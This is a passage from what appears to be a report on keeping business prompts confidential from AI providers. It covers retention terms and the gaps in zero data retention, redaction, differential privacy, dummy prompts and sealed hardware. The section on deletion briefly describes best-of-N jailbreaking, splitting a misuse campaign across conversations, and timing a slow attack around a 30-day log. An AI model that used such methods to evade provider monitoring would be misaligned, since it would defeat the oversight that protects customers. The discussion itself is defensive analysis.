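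If investigators must state a reason and get approval before reading prompt logs, they mainly lose the freedom to browse the logs. They will tend to open records that already look suspicious, as OpenAI did when it chose the first 285 transcripts. Approval also takes time, which matters if an attack is still under way. Any such system therefore needs an emergency route, and someone has to review each use of it afterwards.

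The access record needs protection too. A snooping administrator would learn as much from an entry that reads "suspected leak of drawings by an engineer, see door-badge analysis" as from the investigator's prompt. The organization can put a case number in the ordinary record and keep the reason in a separate file that administrators can't open.

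## How much do short retention and zero data retention protect?

Deleting prompts quickly, or never storing them, keeps an intruder from taking old prompts but not the ones a provider is still processing.

### Old prompts and new ones

Suppose an organization sends 100,000 prompts a day. If its provider keeps them for 30 days, the log holds 3 million prompts that an intruder could steal. If the provider keeps them for 180 days, the log holds 18 million. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it should hold none. But an intruder who copies live traffic gets 100,000 prompts a day no matter how long the provider keeps them.

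Some intruders would do both. If one copies the whole log on arrival and then copies live traffic for *d* days, the total is

*N* × (*R* + *d*),

where *N* is the number of prompts a day and *R* is the retention period in days. An intruder who stays for ten days gets 19 million prompts under 180-day retention, 4 million under 30-day retention and 1 million under ZDR. For a stay of 90 days, the totals are 27 million, 12 million and 9 million. Cutting retention from 180 days to 30 therefore prevents 79% of the loss in the short intrusion but only 56% in the long one.

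Short retention also makes aggregation harder. If five prompts that together suggest a takeover are scattered at random over 180 days, a thief who steals a log covering 30 of those days has a one-in-six chance of getting any particular prompt, and only about a 3.5% chance of getting three or more. Short retention does much less to protect a secret that fits into one recent prompt, such as the manufacturer's question about its engineer's door-badge records, because even a short log will usually include prompts about an investigation that is still under way.

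### What each company keeps

How long a provider keeps prompts depends more on the product than on the company. Providers tend to keep prompts from chat accounts longest, because people want to return to old conversations. By default, OpenAI and Anthropic keep even their business customers' chats indefinitely. Both keep prompts for a much shorter time when a customer connects its own software to a model through an API (application programming interface), according to OpenAI's developer terms and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

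The figures below for personal accounts come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Google's *Gemini* and BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, a third-party tracker. Google's API terms for developers are in *Abuse monitoring*, and its separate terms for cloud customers are in Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*. All the retention periods are defaults for prompts that no safety system has flagged, and some of the newest models have stricter rules.

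| Account | How long the company keeps prompts | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business and Enterprise | Indefinitely; Enterprise customers can set a limit of 90 days or more | August 2026 |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | November 2026 |
| Claude, personal | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | May 2026 |
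| Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely; the customer can set a limit of 30 days or more | Undated |
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | June 2026 |
| Gemini app, personal | 18 months | July 2026 |
| Gemini API for developers | 55 days | February 2026 |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | No abuse-monitoring log | November 2026 |

Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about how long its API keeps data. The June terms give 30 days, but *API and data retention*, as of December 2026, states that the company doesn't keep prompts and completions by default, except for its most capable models. A customer that cares about the difference should get the retention period in writing.

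Anthropic processes the data for Claude on Microsoft's Foundry service, so Anthropic's rules apply. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the customer sets retention separately for each Azure subscription. Anthropic's rules don't cover the other models Microsoft offers.

Providers may keep flagged prompts longer than other prompts. Anthropic keeps them for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven. Google Cloud may keep suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, though customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default. OpenAI can exceed its 30-day limit where reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. A security team that studies malware, or a bank's fraud investigators, will probably trigger more false alarms than the marketing department, so the longest retention may apply to some of the organization's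 most sensitive prompts.

Flagging is also the usual reason a person reads a prompt. For the models that require retention, Anthropic says its staff can't open stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and the system records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter.

The consumer Gemini app is riskier for employees who use it for work. Turning off its activity history cuts retention to 72 hours, according to Google's March 2025 notice. But Google keeps chats that human reviewers have already read for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes the history. An automated assessment by Terms.Law found the same terms in June 2026. Google added in a May 2026 notice that human reviewers may still help with safety work when the history is off.

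### What ZDR leaves out

ZDR covers only particular products and features, and providers usually grant it only on approval. Anthropic's long-standing version, now called Legacy ZDR, applies to the API and to Claude Code when a commercial customer runs it through the API. It doesn't cover the chat apps, Claude for Excel or the Console, a website where developers can test prompts. If a developer tests a confidential prompt in the Console before adding it to the company's software, ZDR doesn't cover that test. At OpenAI, ZDR never applied to personal ChatGPT plans, as The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out.

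Some features can't work without storage. In batch processing, a customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later, so Anthropic keeps the data for 29 days. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's machines, the data can stay there for up to 30 days. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and stored conversations until the customer deletes them, even with ZDR switched on.

Google's exceptions include ordinary research tools. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists several:

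- If a model checks facts against Google Search, Google keeps the resulting queries for three days, without linking them to a customer.
- If it uses Google Maps, Google keeps the prompt and the answer for 30 days.
- The Deep Research agent stores prompts and search results for seven days, unless the customer deletes the session sooner.
- One way of connecting to Gemini, the Interactions API, stores conversations unless the customer's software asks it not to.

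The customer can change the last of these but can't switch off storage for the other three while using them. Google also caches data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours, sometimes on disk, unless the customer turns this off.

A customer can lose ZDR without noticing. If a ZDR customer's request uses an ineligible feature, Anthropic's API generally accepts it and stores whatever data the feature needs. For organizations signed up to Anthropic's US health-privacy arrangement, the API instead rejects most requests that use an ineligible feature. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools fall outside ZDR by default because they run code to filter the results. A routine software update could therefore end ZDR for part of a research agent's work without showing the developer an error.

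Even a customer that avoids all these features leaves some traces. Besides flagged content, Anthropic keeps safety classifiers' results and whatever the law requires. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report them. ZDR also doesn't affect OpenAI's record of administrative changes, such as the addition of users and projects, so a project named after a firm the customer plans to buy could reveal the plan.

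Zero data retention can still make a large difference in court, as it did for the customers exempt from the preservation order in the New York Times case.

### The most capable models

In 2026, ZDR became harder to get for some of the best models. Since June 9, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' retention for its Covered Models on every cloud that offers them. As of late November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Some customers can temporarily use Fable with ZDR for internal business applications, but Anthropic may change or withdraw this exemption. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes a risk report in which Anthropic concedes that the rule would be unpopular with customers used to zero retention.

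OpenAI took the opposite position on August 19. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises to keep offering ZDR and introduces Private Safety Processing. Under this system, prompts stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated software looks for misuse across many of them. If the software raises an alert, OpenAI receives the alert's category and severity but no text.

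OpenAI's developer terms offer less protection than that announcement. As of November, they allow the company to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models by giving written notice. It can then keep the customer's prompts in encrypted logs that nobody reads unless the law requires it. If it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead keep flagged prompts and have staff read them. The two companies' policies are more similar than they looked in August, although Anthropic requires retention by default and OpenAI reserves it for specific customers.

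Anthropic announced a similar system on September 1 in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and alerts the customer, so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. The company planned to introduce the system in phases from the fall of 2026.

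Both schemes move the log but don't delete it. The provider's staff can't browse it, and an intruder at the provider finds no central store to copy. But an intruder who gets into the customer's cloud account and obtains the keys could still take a month of prompts. The provider's software also has to read the text to check it, so the customer must trust that the software sends back only the alert.

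Google uses the term zero data retention (ZDR) more loosely. It may log prompts and responses inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days when the customer uses Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a model with special access for security work. For customers with a master agreement, Google says these logs meet ZDR standards because its staff have no right to review them.

These terms can change within a few months, so a company's review of them can go out of date. On August 25, Google Cloud's list of outside models that require 30-day logging contained only Claude models, and customers could use a form to request an exemption from ordinary abuse logging. By November 23, Google had added four families of OpenAI models to the list and removed the form.

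### Checking the promise

When a request goes through a router, zero data retention (ZDR) is usually a setting that the router uses to choose a host. The host still receives readable text, and nothing in the request can force it to delete that text. Rašić calls the setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule". Dragos found that attackers stole some ZDR requests and that MiniMax opened links in some ZDR requests.

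Each additional company that handles a request adds a chance of failure. If three companies each have an independent 95% chance of honouring the setting, all three will honour it about 86% of the time (0.95³). Rašić advises customers to vet particular hosts and set the router to use only those hosts. Customers should also ask whether those hosts forward requests, since some of the American hosts that Dragos tested evidently did.

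An organization can start with its contract. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* suggests asking where a provider stores data, how long it keeps the data and what it will do with it. A careful customer would also want the contract to list the exceptions, ban forwarding of the data and require notice before the terms change.

Customers can easily test some settings. If a ZDR customer without an exemption sends a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's API should return an error saying that the customer must enable data retention. Google Cloud customers can run a short command to see whether caching is on. These tests would catch a mistake by the customer's own administrator, but they confirm only that the provider has recorded the setting, not that it deletes any data.

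An auditor can get closer by choosing old prompts at random and searching the provider's storage for them. If the auditor searches for 300 prompts that should be gone and finds none, up to 1% of expired prompts could still be there (3/300, by the same rule of thumb that applied to Whisper Leak's false alarms). For an organization that sends 3 million prompts a month, that is up to 30,000 from each month. The auditor must also know where to look. The samples stolen from Together AI, for example, weren't in its ordinary logs.

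When a provider does store data, encryption keys can give the customer continuing evidence of how it is handled. Anthropic lets eligible customers supply their own key for chats, projects and files, and the customer's cloud service records each operation that Anthropic performs with it. The customer could then ask about an unexplained burst of activity at night, for example. The customer can also disable the key, which should make the stored copies unreadable even if Anthropic has not deleted them.

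The customer can also plant its own canary tokens, as Dragos did, with a different one for each provider and route. But if someone uses a token on day 40, that doesn't prove the provider broke a 30-day deletion promise, because a thief could have copied the token on the first day and waited.

### What deletion costs

Deletion makes it harder for a provider to catch attacks spread over many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Channel Insider cites an OpenAI example in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect.

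Customers lose some protection too. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers, and this kind of misuse is hard to spot without a record of normal activity. If a thief uses the pump manufacturer's account for a few requests a night, the provider needs some history of the account's use to notice the change.

A 30-day log can also be too short to reveal a slow attack. Suppose an attacker sends one suspicious request a week, and investigators would need to see ten of them to recognize the plan. Ten weekly requests span 63 days, but a 30-day log never contains more than five. An attacker can read the retention period in the provider's published terms and plan around it. Longer retention would help investigators catch more of these campaigns, but would also leave more prompts from law-abiding customers for an intruder to steal.

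Deletion can also leave the customer without evidence. If the manufacturer discovers after six weeks that its agent paid an invoice twice, the provider, which keeps logs for 30 days, will have deleted the record of which instruction the agent followed. Under ZDR, the provider may never have had a log of it. A company that wants to investigate such mistakes has to keep its own record. The EU's AI Act will require some logs to be kept for six months. At 100,000 prompts a day, an organization that kept everything for that long would have about 18 million prompts on its own systems.

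## Does removing or disguising sensitive content before sending it work?

A detail the customer removes from a prompt can't leak from anyone's log, whereas retention limits only help if the provider keeps its promises. Software removes names and passwords fairly well, but hiding what a prompt is about is much harder, because the model can't give a useful answer without that information.

### Redaction and placeholder names

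A redaction tool finds sensitive items in a prompt, replaces each with a label such as PERSON_1, and puts the real names back into the answer. It uses pattern matching to find items with a fixed format, such as email addresses, and a small language model to recognize the names of people and companies. The list linking labels to names stays on the customer's machine.

*LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,300 artificial prompts. Pattern matching alone caught every email address but missed every personal and company name, so the team added Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that recognizes names. The table shows the share of sensitive items that still left the machine word for word.

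| Content | Redaction | Redaction and rephrasing | The same, with easy prompts answered locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal details in prose | 7.0% | 6.8% | 0% |
| Passwords and keys in settings files | 16.2% | 21.4% | 3.6% |
| Proprietary code | 42.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |

In rephrasing, a small local model rewrites the redacted prompt. This takes about two seconds and made the leaks of passwords and keys worse. In the last column, the local model also answered the prompts it classified as easy, which were 94% of those with personal details but only 38% of those with code. The team didn't measure how good the local answers were.

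A company can improve detection with little effort. One extra rule for the format of employee numbers cut their leak rate from about 80% to zero. A list of project names should work the same way, though the list would also be worth stealing.

Redaction also makes answers worse. Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *PAPILLON*, compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with reference answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4. Redacting the prompts reduced the share that were at least as good as the reference from 88.2% to 77.2%. Realistic substitutes do less damage than labels. In *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026), a model answered 57% of questions about a text correctly after masking, 82% after simple substitution, and 93 to 95% when a language model chose the substitutes. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes a tool that swaps in substitutes and restores the originals on the user's machine, adding about 26 milliseconds.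 But a substitute can change a fact the answer depends on. If the tool replaces a Mexican foundry with a Polish one, for example, the model will give the wrong import duty.

Names are also easier to remove than sensitive facts that a reader can infer from the rest of the text. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested redaction methods in *RedacBench* on 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. They listed every fact a reader could infer from each text and marked those that broke a security policy, such as one that keeps strategic plans confidential. Masking words removed only 36 to 52% of the sensitive facts. The most thorough rewriting removed 81% but preserved only 38% of the harmless facts.

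In one side experiment, a model that redacted a text piece by piece removed 55% of the sensitive facts, compared with 64% when it saw the whole text, because it couldn't tell which early details would become sensitive later. This is a bad sign for agents, which also receive their material in pieces.

### A factory fault with no names

Suppose an engineer at the pump manufacturer writes:

"Since Monday, impellers from Delgado Foundry have cracked at the hub on our Ohio line. We've stopped shipping the Heron, and Karen Wolfe wants an explanation before Baltic Yards starts sea trials on June 12. They don't know yet. Could it be the cheaper alloy we switched to in March?"

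A perfect redaction tool would send:

"Since [DATE], impellers from [COMPANY 1] have cracked at the hub on our [PLACE] line. We've stopped shipping the [PRODUCT], and [PERSON] wants an explanation before [COMPANY 2] starts sea trials on [DATE]. They don't know yet. Could it be the cheaper alloy we switched to in [DATE]?"

A reader still learns that a pump maker has a fault serious enough to halt shipments, suspects its own cost-cutting, and hasn't told a customer whose ship is about to go to sea. The reader may not need long to identify the company. If 300 firms make such pumps, one in 15 supplies shipbuilders, and one in five of those buys its impellers from an outside foundry, four firms are left. The shipbuilder would recognize its own sea trials at once.

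Agyemang and colleagues ran a similar test on 20 prompts that identified people or organizations only by description, such as a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. A judge model classified 19 of the 20 as still identifying their subject after redaction, and all 20 after rephrasing. The judge was a small model that had been given the answers, so it may have overcounted. The result is still plausible, because the relationships in such a prompt are usually what the question is about. Similarly, if the tool also removed the alloy and the cracks from the engineer's prompt, it would remove the question itself.

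### Letting a small model ask the question

The engineer could instead have asked, "What makes a cast pump impeller crack at the hub soon after a change of alloy?" That gives away much less and would probably get nearly as good an answer.

PAPILLON automates the removal of sensitive content from requests. A small model on the customer's machine rewrites the original request to reveal less, the provider's model answers the rewritten version, and the small model uses that answer and the original request to write the final answer. Li, Raghuram and colleagues tested the system on 237 real requests, almost half of which contained financial or corporate information. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model and GPT-4o-mini as the remote one, 85.5% of the answers matched the reference answers in quality, and only 7.5% of the private items reached the provider.

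However, the local model alone scored 81.5%, so sending questions to the outside model added only four percentage points. The gain should be larger on work that a small model can't do, but that model may also fail to write a good question. In one case, PAPILLON turned a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport.

The low leak rate depends on what the instructions are tuned for. Li, Raghuram and colleagues used software to find the instructions that gave the best mix of quality and privacy. Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, repeated the search but rewarded good answers and a high estimate of how many people would fit the description, without counting leaked items. The same 8B model then leaked 35.8% of the items.

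*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) compares several methods using a test that distinguishes sensitive details a task needs from those it doesn't. For example, a peanut allergy is relevant to a request for hiking snacks but not to a request for a Python script. On general requests, Presidio let at least one unnecessary sensitive detail through in 90% of prompts. PAPILLON did so in 3 to 39%, depending on the local model. Huang and colleagues also trained a rewriter, rewarding it for keeping necessary details and penalizing it for leaking any others, and it let at least one unnecessary detail through in 8% of prompts. *Privacy-R1* (2025) describes a similar approach.

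On medical exam questions, rewriting could lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 60.7% correctly by itself but only 49.2% as part of PAPILLON, which tended to drop important symptoms when paraphrasing. The trained rewriter raised the score to 66.7%, still well below the 79.5% that GPT-4o achieved on the original questions.

Huang and colleagues had another model look for clues that could together identify someone. It found such clues in 51% of PAPILLON's rewrites and 40% of the rewrites from their own system. About 7% of all rewrites added a sensitive detail that the user had never mentioned, such as a pet Chihuahua in a question about a child's heart. With coding agents, a rewriter also can't paraphrase a file that the remote model has to edit.

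### Noise and differential privacy

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does. A procedure *M* that adds randomness to data is differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

for any two sets of data *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible results. In words, whatever an observer sees would have been almost as likely if any one record had been different. The number ε sets how close "almost" is, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 means that one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most 1.1. With an ε of 3, the factor is 20.

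To protect a prompt from the provider, the customer has to add noise to it before sending it. The usual method converts each word to an embedding, shifts the embedding at random, and sends the word whose embedding is now nearest. Most versions multiply the privacy parameter ε by the distance between two words' embeddings, so it is harder to tell which of two similar words the user wrote than which of two unrelated words.

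The privacy loss adds up over a text. Meisenbacher, Klymenko and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* that an ε of 3 per word becomes 3*n* for a document of *n* words. For a 50-word prompt that is 150, and *e*^150 is about 10⁶⁵, a bound too large to guarantee any privacy. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) warns that some methods quote ε per word and others per sentence, so a buyer can't compare the advertised numbers directly.

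The method's other weakness is that it changes each word separately, so the surrounding words often reveal the original. Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, showed that language models could connect noisy text with the originals in their training data. But Meisenbacher and colleagues found that a customer can sometimes benefit from the same ability by having a model tidy up the noisy text before sending it. This always made the text more coherent, and in some settings it also made the author harder to identify.

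*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a better result from scrambling individual characters in emails and clinical notes. Models recovered personal details about as rarely as random words, but they recovered ordinary words far more often, so the prompts stayed useful. This means the method can still expose a company's sensitive information when it is written in ordinary words, such as "we've stopped shipping".

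### Hiding among dummy questions

*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines noise with dummy prompts. The customer's software splits the prompt into a beginning and an ending and adds noise to the beginning. A small local model then writes *k* alternative endings, and the software adds noise to these and to the real ending. It shuffles the *k* + 1 versions, sends them all, and keeps only the answer to the real one.

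In the paper's example, the user asks about the top salary for an embedded developer in the car industry with seven years' experience. Four dummy prompts are about embedded engineers in Germany, India, China and Europe. The provider doesn't know which prompt is real, but can see that the user wants to know what embedded engineers earn. Likewise, if every version of the factory prompt began with cracked impellers, the dummies would hide very little.

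The mathematical argument is that shuffling strengthens the noise. If the noise on the endings has strength ε, and *c* is the distance between two possible real endings, the paper gives the strength after shuffling as

ε″ = (1/*c*) × ln[1 + *A* × (8√(*e*^ε × ln(4/δ)) / √(*k* + 1) + 8*e*^ε / (*k* + 1))],

where *A* = (*e*^(*c*ε) − 1) / (*e*^(*c*ε) + 1). For a large crowd, ε″ shrinks roughly with the square root of *k* + 1, so four times as many versions halve the privacy loss.

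The proof only works for large crowds, though. It borrows a result that requires

*k* + 1 ≥ 16 × *e*^ε × ln(2/δ).

With ε at 3 and a 1% allowance for failure, that comes to about 1,700 versions of every prompt. Liu, Guo and colleagues never used more than 49 dummies, so the promised gain from shuffling doesn't apply to their experiments. The guarantee from the noise still holds, but at that setting the noise doesn't hide much. After the software converted the noisy embeddings back into text, only 18 of 20,199 tokens had changed in one test and 323 of 262,051 in another. The protection therefore depends almost entirely on how convincing the dummies are.

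The dummy prompts were fairly convincing. Averaged across groups of 10, 20 and 30 versions, an attack that picked the most natural text found the real prompt 12 to 14% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. When the dummies were random words, the same attack succeeded 75 to 98% of the time. GPT-4o-mini did better than this simple attack, finding the real prompt 23% of the time among 10 versions and 10% of the time among 30, which is two to three times the rate of chance. A stronger model would presumably do better.

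Answer quality fell only slightly, as expected with so few words changed. The method scored 90.6% and 91.3% on two standard classification tests, compared with 92.0% and 91.4% for unprotected text. A rival method that relies on noise alone scored 49.5% on the second test, no better than chance. However, the dummies added computing time. Processing a long prompt with 24 dummies took almost six times as long as processing it alone, even though the versions shared 80% of their text and the server processed that part only once.

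All these tests looked at one prompt at a time, and older evidence suggests that a provider with a customer's history would do much better. In 2010, Sai Teja Peddinti and Nitesh Saxena studied TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random searches to hide the user's real ones. They showed that a search engine with a short record of a user's earlier searches could use ordinary classifiers to identify about half of the real searches, while mistaking almost none of the fake ones for real. A history of prompts could help in the same way, because the factory engineer's next five prompts will probably all be about impellers, while the dummy prompts will keep changing subject.

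### Hiding who is asking

An anonymizing proxy hides who sent a prompt but doesn't change its contents. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, for example, forwards users' prompts so that the provider sees DuckDuckGo's network address instead of theirs. The answers are as good as before, but the proxy's operator can also read the prompts. A standard called Oblivious HTTP avoids this by having the user encrypt the request for a gateway at the provider's end and send it through a relay run by somebody else. The relay can see the user's network address but can't read the request, which reaches the gateway without that address.

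Removing an organization's name from a prompt helps only if nothing else identifies the organization. Agyemang and colleagues point out that it is pointless if the provider knows the employer from its billing records. An API key also identifies the organization, even if the prompt goes through a relay. The text itself can identify the sender too, as Pham and colleagues found with coding-agent users. A proxy therefore works best for a self-contained question that any firm might ask. For the redacted factory prompt, a proxy would remove the billing record but leave the mention of sea trials in the text.

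### One secret in thousands of prompts

Under differential privacy, privacy losses add up across prompts as well as words. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) notes, in discussing how numbers leak from a firm's linked prompts, that if each of *n* releases has a guarantee of ε, the combined guarantee weakens to *n*ε. A thousand prompts, each with a strict ε of 0.1, have a combined ε of 100.

The practical danger is that someone can average many disguised versions of a value to estimate the real one. If the manufacturer adds new random noise to a confidential price each time it appears, some versions will be too high and others too low, and the errors will tend to cancel out in the mean. In *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026), an attacker's estimate of a hidden value was off by 16.5% after one query and by only 5.9% after 16. Choosing one false price and always reusing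 it prevents this.

Reuse creates a different problem, because anything that stays the same links the prompts that contain it. If COMPANY_1 always means the same foundry, one missed name would unmask the label everywhere, as with the SEC's permanent letter codes. If the tool misses a name 7% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of 50 mentions is

1 − 0.93⁵⁰ ≈ 97%.

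A tool that recognizes a name once will usually recognize it again, so the true figure is lower. But employees misspell names and paste in files where the names look different.

A sensible compromise is to keep labels and false values constant within one task and change them for the next. That limits how much one slip can reveal, but if the same price appears in many tasks, someone reading the logs could estimate it by averaging the false values.

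### Keeping counts instead of text

Providers can also store less, for instance by keeping statistics about prompts and deleting the text. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), Google's counterpart to Clio, adds differential privacy to this approach. Unlike Clio's safeguards, its protection doesn't depend on a model following instructions.

*SHIP* (2026) describes a system in which a model extracts keywords from each conversation. The system groups similar conversations using a method that includes random noise. It then counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts, and keeps only the keywords with the highest resulting counts. A model writes the group's summary from those keywords. A project name that appears in only one conversation will almost certainly not be among them.

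Google has since used Urania to study how people make images with AI. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) describes the study and summarizes Urania's earlier tests. In those tests, an attack meant to detect whether a particular conversation was in the data had little success, and evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those of a system without its privacy protection. The attack on Clio by Annamalai and colleagues isn't a fully independent test of Urania, because Peter Kairouz of Google co-wrote both the paper on that attack and the paper on Urania.

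Differential privacy protects a single conversation, or at best a single person, but a company's secret may be in hundreds of conversations. Suppose a provider publishes how many conversations each month concern moving a pump factory to Mexico. To protect one conversation with an ε of 1, it adds noise that typically shifts the count by about one. The count is usually 40, but when a manufacturer starts planning such a move, 200 of its employees ask about it, and the provider publishes something close to 240. Nobody can tell from the count whether any particular employee asked, but other pump makers can see that somebody is planning to move.

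If 200 records can change together, the ε for the whole group is 200 rather than 1. Protecting the company as strictly as a single conversation would take noise of about 200, which would hide the normal figure of 40. The provider could instead count no more than five conversations from any one customer and add noise of only about five. It would need to know which accounts belong to the same company, which is easy for business accounts but hard when employees use personal accounts.

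The provider also has to delete the original prompts, because an intruder will take them if they are kept alongside the statistics. However, deleting them leaves investigators with only keywords.

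## Can sealed hardware keep prompts from the provider?

Confidential computing is meant to let a customer send a complete prompt without the provider's staff being able to read it. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor designed to keep data unreadable even to the machine's operator. This works well against a curious employee or an intruder who has taken over the host's ordinary software, but less well against someone who can open the server. The customer also still has to trust the companies that made the chips and wrote the software.

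### How a sealed machine receives a prompt

Ordinary encryption protects a prompt on the network and on disk. But the prompt sits in memory in readable form while the model processes it, as Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*. Confidential computing closes that gap. If the purchasing analyst sent the supplier's contract to a sealed machine, the process would go roughly like this:

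1. The processor sets aside memory for a virtual machine and encrypts it with keys that the host's operating system never has.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the processor uses a hash function to compute a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. That software creates a public key for encrypting messages and a private key for decrypting them. The private key never leaves the protected area.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key, which is called remote attestation. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
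5. The analyst's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one published for code that outsiders have examined. If the two differ, it sends nothing.
6. If they match, it encrypts the contract and the question with the public key. Only the software in the protected area can decrypt them, and it encrypts the answer before sending it back.

Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover them too. NVIDIA's recent chips have a confidential mode that encrypts the traffic between the main processor and the GPU. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, this mode still depends on a trusted main processor from a company such as Intel or AMD. A flaw in an Intel chip can therefore undo NVIDIA's protection.

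Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes the benefit as a separation of roles in which one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data. But attestation only identifies the software, so flawed software still passes if its fingerprint matches the published one. The flaw in SGLang could have exposed even NEAR AI's confidential requests.

### What outsiders can check

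The working systems differ most in who checks the attestation statement, and against what.

| System | What outsiders can check | Whom the customer must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Apple chips (2024) | Every production release, a public log of releases, some source code | Apple, which designs the chips, writes the software and runs the machines |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud (2026) | The same kinds of material, promised for later in 2026 | Apple's software, Google's data centres, and Intel, NVIDIA and Google as chip makers |
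| Google's Private AI Compute (2025) | Fingerprints of the programs, and a summary of an outside audit | Google, which also checks the attestation |
| Cohere's Model Vault (2026) | The software that runs the model, once Cohere publishes it | Cohere's software, the chip makers and whoever guards the servers |

Willison (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software of every production release and to have users' devices check that a machine is running published software before sending it data. If Apple wanted to spy on one company with a special version, it would have to put that version in the public log, where a researcher might notice it. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers inspect a release, run it on a Mac and check that the log is consistent. Apple also released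 the source code for some components. For the rest, researchers have to work out what the compiled program does, which is much slower than reading source code.

The rules in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* forbid keeping user data after the answer is sent, even for logging or debugging, and deny Apple's staff access to it during processing. This protects an employee who asks an iPhone to summarize an email, but the service only runs Apple's own AI features, so a company can't use it to run its legal drafting tool privately.

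Google's system relies on Google to check the servers. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), an audit by the security firm NCC Group, describes how this works. The phone encrypts its request with a Google public key. An internal Google service holds the matching private key and uses it only for servers that Borg Prime, Google's central scheduler, has approved. Borg Prime approves a server after checking its attestation.

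Anderson and colleagues conclude that outsiders could get the data only if Google, "as a whole organization, decides to do so". This restriction protects well against a rogue administrator but may be less useful against a government, which can address a legal order to the whole organization. Apple could also receive such an order, but releasing changed software to comply would leave a public trace.

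The audit took 100 person-days and didn't cover the AMD-based platform on which the intermediate servers run. The auditors had to take some of Google's answers on trust. For example, they watched by screen share as Google crashed three programs, and saw that no copy of the memory appeared. They found that developers could open the programs' error messages, which might contain user data. Google replied that its software strips everything except fixed text from those messages, but conceded that it couldn't rule out bugs.

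In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promised to let outside experts inspect the attestation in later releases. At launch, Google published only fingerprints of the programs, which reveal that a program has changed but not what it does.

Since 2026, businesses have had more options for using sealed hardware with their own software. Google Cloud offers code that lets a customer's app encrypt prompts so that only the attested server can read them. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, runs each customer's models separately in Model Vault and plans to publish the software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log prompts. OpenAI introduced Private Inference on September 29 and announced a pilot with a small group of business customers on November 25, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026).

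Sealed hardware still handles very little of the traffic on the open market. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) estimates that providers using it carry at most 0.5% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter. Miller also reports that the three providers OpenRouter disconnected after the Dragos experiment apparently included Phala, which runs models only on sealed hardware. This doesn't prove that a prompt escaped from a sealed machine, because a router or reseller that decrypts a request can copy the prompt before it reaches the sealed machine. Customers therefore need to know where the encryption ends as well as where the model runs.

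### Attacks through the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips, known as trusted execution environments (TEEs). Intel calls its TEEs SGX and TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV. All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that the attacker fits between the processor and a memory module.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it breaks |
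|---|---|---|
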